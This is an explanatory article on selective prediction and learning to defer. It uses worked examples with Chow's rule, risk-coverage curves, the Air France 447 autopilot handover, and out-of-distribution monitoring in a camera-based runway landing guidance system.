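# Learning to Defer and Selective Prediction: When a Model Should Hand Over to a Human

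## What it means for a model to abstain or hand over

Selective prediction and learning to defer are machine learning methods for deciding when an automated system should leave a decision to someone else. In selective prediction, a model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Learning to defer means training a model to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human expert's. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues found in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that most applied work on abstaining concerns medicine. Engineers have also tried it on banknote sorting, loan decisions and handwritten digits. Pilots and drivers face a similar problem with physical control when an autopilot disconnects or a car alerts its driver to take the wheel.

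An ordinary classifier always answers. Given a picture, it computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable one, even if that probability is low. A system that can abstain adds a rejector, which decides whether the model answers or the case goes to a human. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject an input. The first is ambiguity, which occurs when the input lies where the classes overlap or where the model is too simple to tell them apart. More training data may not help in these cases. The second is novelty, which occurs when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers estimate novelty with an out-of-distribution score. The class probabilities of most classifiers reflect only ambiguity, so a model can return a high probability for an object of a kind absent from its training data.

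### Abstaining, deferring and handing over control

When a model abstains, it makes no prediction, and the next step is decided outside the model. That step need not involve a person. In the ranking and recommendation systems that *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) covers, abstaining often means that the system falls back on a default ranking or withholds an automated intervention.

Deferring passes one decision to one decision-maker. For example, a model may pass a chest X-ray to a radiologist, who reads it and records a finding. The image stays the same however long she takes to open it, and no further decision is needed once she has answered.

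Handing over continuous control is different because the aircraft or car keeps moving while the human works out what is going on. The person has to take the controls in whatever state the machine left them and keep steering. The takeover time is how long the person needs to regain control after being alerted, and the time budget is how long after the alert they have before they must be in control. If the takeover time is longer than the time budget, the person will regain control too late, however skilled they are.

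Research papers have sometimes treated deferral and handing over control as one problem. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, motivated their method with a driving network that disengages in advance and alerts the human driver, "hopefully not sleeping at that time". Their mathematics tightly controls the network's error rate but has no term for the driver.

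### Chow's rule

The theory began with machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked on characters blurred by worn type or by noise in the reading device, and treated each reading as a bet with known stakes: assign a cost to every outcome, then minimise the expected cost. The rule that the field named after him, from this paper and a second one in 1970, fits on one line. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it in its modern form. A correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs a fixed amount c. Write p for the probability of the likeliest class given the input. Then

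reject if p ≤ 1 − c, and otherwise answer with the likeliest class.

An answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Rejecting has a loss of c. Rejection is therefore better when p is below 1 − c, and the two options are equal when p is exactly 1 − c. Researchers usually take c to be less than 0.5, because with a larger c the rule would accept some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

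Take c = 0.2, so that the threshold is 0.8, and five scanned characters:

| Scan | Probability of likeliest class | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | answer |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | answer |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | answer |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | reject |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | reject |

The three answers have a combined expected loss of 0.25 and the two rejections add 0.40, for a total of 0.65. Either answering all five or rejecting all five would give an expected loss of 1.00.

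All this assumes that the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The problem is worse with deep neural networks, whose probabilities can be hard to estimate well. But an error does harm only if it moves an input across the threshold. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Similarly, a ten-point error would send scan 3 to the wrong pile but wouldn't change the decision on scan 1.

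### The risk–coverage curve

Often nobody can say what c should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a cost to disengaging an autopilot. Researchers usually avoid this problem by leaving the costs out and evaluating the model at every threshold.

Coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, and the deferral rate is one minus coverage. The selective risk is the share of kept cases that the model gets wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and normally raises the risk too. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk–coverage trade-off, and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve is still a standard measure. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, traces it by sweeping the threshold from 0 to 1, then reports the area under it and the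 risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

For the five scans, lowering the threshold past one scan at a time gives five points:

| Scans kept | Coverage | Expected error rate on kept scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1–2 | 40% | 5.0% |
| 1–3 | 60% | 8.3% |
| 1–4 | 80% | 13.8% |
| 1–5 | 100% | 20.0% |

These points form a rising line when plotted against coverage, and Chow's rule with c = 0.2 gives the point at 60% coverage.

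That curve assumes the probabilities are correct, whereas a measured curve uses the true labels. If the model misread scan 3 and got the other four right, the error rates would be 0, 0, 33%, 25% and 20%, and the curve would have a hump in the middle. With five cases that is luck, but a hump across thousands of cases would mean that the confidence score ranks the inputs badly, placing wrong answers above right ones.

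An image classifier can make far fewer errors by abstaining on a minority of pictures. Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their algorithm sorts labelled examples by the network's confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted pictures below a chosen target. With a target of 1%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, the network classified 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it classified 96%. These results date from 2017, and CIFAR-10 is now an easy dataset. The guarantee also holds only for new pictures drawn from the same source as the labelled ones, and it does not cover the pictures the network turned away.

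### When the human is worse still

Somebody has to read the rejected scans. Say they go to a clerk who misreads one scan in five on average. The flat charge of c = 0.2 then seems fair, since it equals the clerk's average error rate. But people, too, find some inputs harder than others. So add one more number for each scan, the clerk's own chance of getting it wrong:

| Scan | Model's chance of error | Clerk's chance of error | Chow's rule | Whoever is likelier right |
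|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | model | model |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | model | model |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | model | clerk |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | clerk | clerk |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | clerk | model |
| Expected errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Chow's rule hands scan 5 to the clerk because the model has close to a 50% chance of reading it correctly, but the clerk's chance is below 50%. This removes the expected saving, so the model alone, the clerk alone and the two together under Chow's rule all make one error in expectation. Sending each scan to whichever of them is more likely to read it correctly lowers the expected number of errors to 0.75. The clerk reads two scans under either rule.

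The better policy, in which the model keeps scans 1, 2 and 5, would look worse on the risk–coverage curve. At 60% coverage, the model's expected error rate is 18.3% under that policy, against 8.3% if it keeps scans 1, 2 and 3. The curve leaves out how the clerk does on the remaining scans, so a designer who tunes a system on it alone may well choose the worse combination of model and clerk.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, made this point the basis of learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma and is poor at the non-pigmented kind. A rule based on the model's confidence sends those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. They also proved how the two approaches relate: learning to reject is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss is the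 same on every input. Their training loss therefore charges each deferred case with the human's actual error on it, in place of the flat c. With every error costing the same, the best possible rule is the one in the last column of the table. In the notation of Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, where m is the human's answer, y the true class and x the input, it reads

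defer if P(m = y | x) ≥ p.

The experiments in the original paper support the idea, but they used simulated humans, an important limitation for all the work that builds on them. Madras and colleagues had trouble getting data on real decisions, so they used a second classifier as a stand-in for the human and trained it with a piece of information that the model lacked. In one test, which used criminal defendants' records to predict reoffending, they made the stand-in unreliable by flipping its predictions with 30% probability for defendants younger than average. A model that had learned to defer sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. At every deferral rate, this pair was more accurate than one that deferred without regard to the stand-in's weaknesses, and the best pairs beat both the stand-in and a classifier working alone. Unlike a real person, though, the stand-in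 had fixed weaknesses, did not tire, and was always available.

### What the comparison leaves out

The term P(m = y | x), the probability that the human is correct, depends only on the input x. It stays the same whether the human is starting or ending a shift, and whether they have an hour or four seconds to decide. This gap suggests four questions about any policy that hands work to a person: whether it uses any measure of the person's readiness, allows for the time available, considers what the person knows of the situation, and tracks how often they have recently been called on.

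Readiness means the person's present ability to take over, including alertness, posture, workload, knowledge of the situation and practised skill. Mou and colleagues observe that most work on deferral assumes a human of fixed reliability. They instead write the human's chance of being right with a time index, P_t(m_t = y | x), so the best rule changes over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the clerk example, if tiredness raises the chance of misreading scan 4 from 0.15 to 0.35, the model should keep that scan.

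Time hardly matters for a scan that can wait for review. In a moving vehicle, a handover depends on the chance that the human will be both in control and right before time runs out. That chance is close to zero for even an excellent driver who needs ten seconds and has six.

Madras and colleagues assumed that the human has information the model lacks. That is reasonable for a doctor who can order more tests, but someone who was attending to something else when the alert sounded may know less than the model. The model may not be much help to that person either. Leitão (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, notes that a classifier trained jointly with its rejector specialises in the cases it keeps, which leaves it useless as an adviser on the cases it passes on.

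The obvious worry about recent calls is overload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes its framework as the first to model human accuracy as a function of accumulated workload. The mix of cases can matter as well as their number. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. The methods were set to defer about 10% of all cases, but they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. The team then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images each, all passed on by a deferral method. People who received mostly one type of galaxy, whichever type it was, were less accurate on that type than people who received a balanced mix. The likeliest explanation, which rests on exploratory analysis, is that a long run of the same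 answer made participants doubt correct judgements. The participants were not specialists, and the result may not apply to reading X-rays. Still, it casts doubt on an assumption in the clerk's column of the table, that the human's error rates stay the same whichever cases the policy sends.

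## Air France 447: a handover the crew was not ready for

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected four minutes and 23 seconds before impact because the aircraft's airspeed readings no longer matched. Search teams raised the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. France's civil aviation accident investigators, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), used the recordings to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

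Machine learning played no part in the accident. The autopilot switched off under a rule that engineers had written, which compared sensor readings with fixed limits. But the rule served as a rejector, and like most deferral methods it relied on an assumption about how well the human would perform.

### The disconnection rule

The A330 has three forward-facing tubes, called Pitot probes, that take in the oncoming air, and three separate computers that convert the pressure into an airspeed. If one airspeed differs too much from the other two, the autopilot's computers discard it and keep working. If they discard two, the autopilot disconnects, and so does the autothrust, which controls the engines. On flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, a fault that usually clears within a minute or two.

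The computers that move the control surfaces run their own check on the three measured speeds. They normally use the median, and if it drops by more than 30 knots in a second, they change the control law, the set of rules that turns a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The A330's normal law prevents this even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The computers on flight 447 switched to an alternate law, so the pilots took over an aircraft that had no such protection and responded differently in roll from what they were used to.

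Nothing in this logic refers to the pilots. Chow's rule at least includes a fixed penalty for each rejection, but this logic had no penalty for a handover. Regulators had considered the crew at certification, when they rated the loss of all airspeed information as a "major" failure, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". They based that rating on the assumption that a crew would keep the aircraft steady, diagnose the fault quickly and apply the right procedure.

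### From disconnection to impact

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the disconnection. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, was the pilot flying. The copilot in the left-hand seat was 37 and had 6,547 hours. The table gives times in minutes and seconds from the disconnection.

| Time | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
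| 0:00 | Autopilot and then autothrust disconnect; the aircraft rolls right | The pilot flying announces that he has the controls and moves the stick left and back |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly | His colleague asks what it is |
| 0:11 | The nose is rising towards 11 degrees | His colleague calls out "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots | His colleague has asked him several times to descend |
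| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously | The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling back |
| about 1:01 | All three speeds agree, at 185 knots; the aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet | The pilot flying is still pulling back |
| 1:37 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 4:23 | The recording ends | |

The fault that caused the handover was over in about a minute. By then the aircraft had climbed steeply, lost roughly 90 knots and begun to stall.

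The pilot flying had his hand on the stick within seconds, which was a fast takeover by that measure, but he never regained control, so takeover time measured to that point has no end. The time budget is harder to determine. Less than a minute passed before the aircraft left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly, but a calmer response would have left more time, because the crew's own inputs used up much of that minute. BEA notes that under the alternate law the aircraft practically holds level flight without any forward or backward movement of the stick. The pilot needed to keep the wings level and, before long, to add thrust, because the autothrust had disconnected with the engines at 84% on their power gauge and level flight required 95%.

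### What the crew saw and heard

A loud alarm and a red message signalled that the autopilot was off. Later messages on the aircraft's central warning screen reported the loss of autothrust and the change of control law, but none reported a problem with the airspeed readings. The check that changed the control law was designed specifically to detect blockage of several probes, so the computers had already isolated the cause, while the crew saw only its consequences. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

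The pilots were hardly better informed than the autopilot, unlike the human whom Madras and colleagues assumed. They could hear the ice crystals and feel the aircraft move, but their speed displays relied on the same blocked probes as the autopilot. The blockage also made the displayed altitude drop by about 330 feet, although the aircraft had not descended by that much. BEA suggests that the pilot at the controls may have first pulled back on the stick partly to regain this height, but it could not fully explain why he kept pulling.

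Some of the automation also kept giving guidance after the handover. The flight director is a pair of bars on each pilot's main display that shows which way to steer. It disappeared when the speeds disagreed and came back by itself when two of them matched. Four seconds before the long stall warning, it returned in a mode that directed the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute, but recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down. The recorders did not store the position of the bars, so investigators had to reconstruct it. They thought the pilot had probably tried to follow the bars.

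Later the stall warning became misleading. The system discarded measurements of the wing's angle to the airflow whenever all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the airflow was considered too slow for a valid reading. The warning therefore stopped while the plane was deep in the stall. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

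### Awake, but not ready

A system that checked only for drowsiness would probably have judged this crew ready to take over. The voice recording contains no sign of sleepiness, and the pilot flying had his seat in a position that suited his build. But the pilots lacked knowledge of the situation and practised skill. They were in cloud, at night, in light turbulence, and the pilot flying had been worrying aloud about the weather for half an hour. Nobody had mentioned the risk of losing the airspeed readings.

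Neither copilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude, where airliners fly almost entirely on autopilot. After basic training, their only stall exercises had been one or two simulator sessions, in about 1998 and 2004. These took place at around 10,000 feet, and the trainee expected the stall warning. Both had practised handling unreliable airspeed within the previous few months, but that exercise produced none of the warning messages that filled the screen on flight 447. They recognised that the speeds were wrong but did not connect this with the procedure they had learned.

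BEA found the two pilots' inputs excessive and their teamwork poor, but it also compared the accident with seventeen other flights that had lost airspeed readings in similar conditions. Those crews also found the situation hard to analyse, rarely called for the procedure, and often thought the stall warning made no sense. The cases known before the accident had ended without a large departure from the flight path, so the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators considered the risk under control. They had not noticed that crews mostly failed to respond in the way the safety case depended on.

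### Startle and surprise

Investigators attributed much of the first reaction to startle and surprise, which are easy to confuse. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, define surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, and even an expected loud bang can cause it. A slow, quiet fault can surprise a pilot without startling him. Startle raises stress, which interferes with thinking and fine control. A surprised person has to replace his explanation of what is happening before he can choose the right action.

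To measure the effect of surprise, Landman and colleagues put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice in a moving simulator. Each pilot first had a briefing on stall recovery and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. In one test he knew that a stall was coming at a landmark. In the other he believed that the stall exercises were over and that he was about to judge illusions of movement. The experimenters asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale near the throttles, and while he looked down a simulated tailwind cut his airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots took the tests in one order and half in the other. The team then checked four steps of the standard recovery:

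| Recovery step | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push soon and long enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots completed fewer recovery steps when the stall was unexpected, and none completed more. The pilots also took 4.1 seconds to respond to the unexpected stall, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected it, though some of that delay must come from looking away. All of them recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Many missed steps even when they expected the stall, so the briefing had not made them fully proficient. These pilots had practised stalls earlier in the same session, whereas the copilots of flight 447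 had gone years without a stall exercise.

A more recent experiment points to startle instead. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short flights alone in a simulated light aircraft. Six of the flights included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a false stall warning. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and had to click a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Their speed at this task showed how much attention they had to spare. After each flight they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

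Pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on the startle scale, after allowing for differences between pilots and between events. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. The startle effect was small, at about a fifth of a second across the full scale. An engine failure slowed answers by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even with startle and surprise accounted for. In the three events that forced the pilot to correct the aircraft's movement by hand, the slowing lasted for all 28 seconds of measurement, but it soon faded after the lightning strike. The design cannot fully separate the effect of flying by hand from that of other features of those events, but an autopilot disconnection always requires the pilot to fly by hand.

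The two results are compatible, because Landman and colleagues tested whether pilots carried out a learned procedure, while Chen and colleagues tested how quickly pilots handled simple information. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their surprising events were too easy to explain to require much rethinking. The pilots in both experiments knew they were safe, so the effects could well be larger in a real emergency.

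### What a better handover could have offered

The decision to disconnect was itself correct, because the autopilot had no valid airspeed, and an autopilot that steers by false speeds can be worse than none. In December 2010 the European regulator, EASA, told crews in this situation not to re-engage the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent with flight for 30 seconds, because it might otherwise pitch the aircraft violently.

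But the reply covers only whether to hand over, not what the crew receives at that moment. Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed does not need a speed reading. The pilots set a known nose angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft safe while they look for the fault. The nose angle comes from inertial sensors that do not depend on the probes. In principle, the automation could have shown those two values immediately, or held them for a short time. BEA did not propose this, and holding the values would carry risks in turbulence.

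Its recommendations were more modest. It asked EASA to study a dedicated warning that would identify the problem when the computers detect it. It also asked for a review of whether pilots should have to switch the flight director back on themselves, and of how its bars behave during a stall warning. Other recommendations covered a visual stall indication and a stall warning that works at very low measured speeds. All of these could help even with no valid airspeed reading.

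Earlier notice would have been harder to provide. The airspeed readings were first disturbed about one second before the autopilot disconnected, so an alert based on them could not have given the crew time to prepare. Preparation depended instead on the crew's decisions and training. The captain could have stayed until the aircraft had crossed the storm belt, which would have delayed his rest by about fifteen minutes, though leaving when he did was common practice at the airline. Air France has since added simulator sessions on flying without reliable airspeed, including at high altitude, and BEA asked for pilots' training to include surprise.

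After the accident, EASA's test pilots simulated the blockage of several probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. Because they were evaluating the fault, they presumably knew it was coming. In the stall experiment, 16 of 20 pilots began by pushing the nose down when they knew the stall was coming, compared with 6 when they didn't.

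## Visual landing guidance: confidence thresholds and out-of-distribution scores

The autopilot on flight 447 had three airspeed readings to compare, but a neural network that reads camera images often has no second instrument for comparison, so engineers have to estimate its reliability from the image and the network's own calculations. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper on what the regulator expects of machine learning in aviation, includes such a system as a use case. The system, built by the Swiss company Daedalean, finds a runway in images from a forward-facing camera and shows the pilot of a light aircraft how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path.

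The pilot flies the aircraft throughout, and the system just adds information to a cockpit display. When the system stops working, the pilot takes back only the job of judging the approach.

### From camera image to guidance

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system in detail. The camera takes six images a second, and one network searches each image for runways. Once the pilot has selected a runway, a second network receives a crop of the image, 128 pixels square, and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape, such as the point where its edges would meet if extended. Ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers and the runway's width, which it looks up in a database. A filter smooths the result over successive images.

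The pilot sees the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its horizontal and vertical deviation from the glide slope, the straight line down to the runway. Each output comes with an uncertainty and a flag showing whether it is valid.

The operational design domain covers daytime approaches to hard-surface runways with visible markings. Visibility must be at least 4 km and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft must be between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent angle of 2.5 to 8 degrees and within 5 degrees of the centreline. A satellite navigation receiver can check the limits on position. Limits on image properties, such as brightness and contrast, require a check of the image itself.

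EASA asks designers to monitor in flight whether the inputs stay within the operational design domain, whether the outputs stay within their performance limits, and whether confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level. The input check covers the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. In the landing use case, if the system detects an out-of-distribution input or estimates a high uncertainty, it disables its outputs and the pilot can't use the system.

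### Four ways to score an image

The oldest confidence score comes from the last layer of a classifier, which produces one raw number, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The confidence score is the largest softmax probability. Suppose a network has the classes runway, road and river, and an image gives logits of 10, 5 and 4. The softmax probability of a runway is 0.991. A second image with logits of 3, −2 and −3 provides much weaker evidence for a runway but gets the same score, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits.

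The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The energy is −10.0 for the first image and −3.0 for the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. However, an unfamiliar object that looks enough like a runway can produce a large logit, which can result in both a high softmax probability and a low energy. During a test flight, Daedalean's system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the two ends of a runway.

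A third approach uses the features, the numbers in one of the network's inner layers, instead of the final answer. Engineers record the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features lie from them. The Mahalanobis distance scales this by how much the features vary in training. Suppose one feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A new image with features 7 and 1.3 is one standard deviation away on the first and three on the second. If the features are uncorrelated, its distance is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. This score fails when the network has not learned a feature that separates the new object from the old ones. If all its features respond to converging lines, a straight road can have features close to those of the training runways and so get a small distance.

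The fourth score measures how much several networks disagree. Daedalean trained four copies of its runway-measuring network from different random starting weights. Suppose they place the near end of the runway at 60, 61, 59 and 60 pixels in one image, and at 40, 75, 58 and 67 in another. The average is 60 both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.7 to 13 pixels. Disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement is only limited evidence that the answer is correct, because networks with the same design and training images can make the same mistake.

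Daedalean based its out-of-distribution score on this ensemble because the network outputs measurements rather than classes, so softmax does not apply. Each copy also estimates the uncertainty of its own measurements. The system adds the average of those estimates to the variance between the copies, scales the total by its typical size in training, and compares it with a threshold. As Balduzzi and colleagues note, this can reject a familiar scene that is hard to measure. Using only the variance between the copies would avoid that.

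All four scores can miss a confident error on a familiar-looking input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls these in-distribution errors and notes that engineers can rarely explain them. Conversely, a network can handle an image well even if it is unlike the training data. On some of Daedalean's test approaches, the error came from outside the network, and no score computed from the image could have detected it. The database held the wrong runway width, so the system miscalculated height and distance even though it had measured the image normally.

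### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, engineers compute the score on images that the network did not train on. Daedalean used valid runway crops and crops without a runway that had been falsely detected on its own flights. The table shows three of the thresholds it considered, as multiples of the 99th percentile of the training scores. Balduzzi and colleagues report the other two columns as recall and precision, and both change with the threshold as expected if valid crops count as positives.

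| Threshold | Valid crops kept | Kept crops that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

Daedalean chose a threshold of 0.66, which rejects 3.6% of valid crops. Raising it to 1.06 would cut that to 0.9%, but about one in eight accepted crops would contain no runway. The last column also depends on how many false detections the test set contained.

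These are measured rates, without the guarantee on selective risk that Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm provides. That guarantee has a small probability of failure, δ. In the simplest case, a threshold fixed in advance accepts 1,000 held-out images and the network gets every one right. If the true error rate were b, the probability of no errors on n images would be (1 − b)^n. Setting this equal to δ = 0.001 with n = 1,000 gives b = 0.69%, so engineers can be 99.9% confident that the true rate is no higher. In practice the algorithm searches for the threshold, so it has to divide δ among its attempts. With 2,000 labelled images it makes 11 attempts, and the bound for 1,000 accepted images with no errors rises to 0.93%.

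This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but successive frames of a landing are nearly identical. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors of the runway-measuring network stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. If mistakes come in blocks of that length, 1,000 consecutive frames provide about as much evidence as 56 independent images, and the bound rises from 0.69% to about 12%. Adding new landings therefore helps more than adding frames from the same landings. To illustrate their own performance bounds, Balduzzi and colleagues assumed a million test images, which they equate to 46 hours of flight with a runway in view and about six weeks' work for 20 annotators.

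The guarantee also holds only if conditions in flight match those in the held-out data. If a network is wrong on 0.2% of accepted images in clear air and 8% in haze, and 5% of the held-out images are hazy, its overall error rate is 0.59%. With the same network and threshold, the rate rises to 4.1% in a week when half the approaches are hazy. Daedalean's data included too little bad weather and no runways wider than 50 metres. The team also left one runway out of its error bounds because its network's measurements there were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data.

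An out-of-distribution monitor is supposed to detect such changes, but engineers estimate its miss rate from the unfamiliar images they thought to collect. Its performance on false detections from past flights may not carry over to images affected by haze or a dirty lens.

### False alarms over one approach

Even a low false-alarm rate per image can make a false alarm likely at some point during a landing. At 68 knots, a light aircraft takes 90 seconds to fly from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, and the camera takes 540 images in that time. If each valid image has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^540, or 42%.

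Correlation between frames changes this a great deal. Suppose alarms last as long as the network's errors, so that each three-second block of 18 frames either sets off an alarm throughout or not at all. The approach then contains 30 independent chances of a false alarm instead of 540.

| False-alarm rate per frame | Expected frames with an alarm | Chance of any alarm, independent frames | Chance of any alarm, three-second blocks |
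|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 42% | 3% |
| 1% | 5.4 | 99.6% | 26% |
| 3.6% | 19 | almost 100% | 67% |

The last row uses the rate at Daedalean's chosen threshold. Both assumptions give the same expected number of frames with an alarm, but with correlation those frames are grouped into fewer, longer episodes. Real alarms would fall between the two columns, and nobody has published how long Daedalean's alarms last.

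Engineers often suppress brief alarms by waiting for several in a row. If frames are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1% per frame, requiring three consecutive alarms reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 0.05% per approach. If false alarms instead come in three-second blocks, the chance stays at 26%, because each one already lasts 18 frames. Waiting also delays true alarms, though it makes the alarm switch on and off less often when a score hovers around the threshold.

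The same problem affects the calculations for Daedalean's runway detector, which drops a runway after a set number of consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that if the detector misses the runway in 10% of frames and the limit is ten misses, the chance of losing the runway during five minutes of tracking is about 1.6 in ten million. They assumed independent frames for simplicity and say that a complete assessment would account for correlation between frames. Ten frames last only 1.7 seconds, so if the misses came in three-second blocks, the detector would almost certainly lose the runway at least once.

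Lowering the false-alarm rate means accepting more missed detections. Suppose the scores of valid images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of bad images follow the same curve centred on 3. A designer who allows a false alarm on one approach in 100 needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.034% per three-second block. The threshold is then 3.4, and the monitor misses 66% of bad images. If the designer instead allows the monitor to miss at most 5% of bad images, the threshold falls to 1.36 and 94% of approaches have a false alarm. Meeting both requirements would take a score that separated the curves by about five standard deviations.

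### How well the scores work

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines the two measures that researchers usually report. AUROC summarises how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs across all thresholds, with 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The invented score above would have an AUROC of 98% and an FPR95 of 9%.

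Simple scores do far worse on a standard test. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had to recognise images from five other collections as unfamiliar. The highest softmax probability averaged an AUROC of 75.3% and an FPR95 of 80.4%, and energy was barely better, at 76.8% and 80.0%. So a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images also let through about four in five of the unfamiliar ones. Newer methods try to beat these baselines, and results depend heavily on the network and the images.

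Those measures also don't show whether the network's answer was right. Dario and colleagues tested that on runway detection, with 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that their network had not seen. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else or placed the box too inaccurately. The first of three monitors checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain. The second checked brightness, saturation and two other image properties against their range in training. The third compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections. The table gives their results, recalculated as coverage and selective risk.

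| Monitor | Coverage | Share of errors caught | Error rate on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 80% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 81% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 89% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 59% | 48% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network had handled most of the rejected images correctly. The monitor based on internal features caught the most errors relative to the number of images it rejected.

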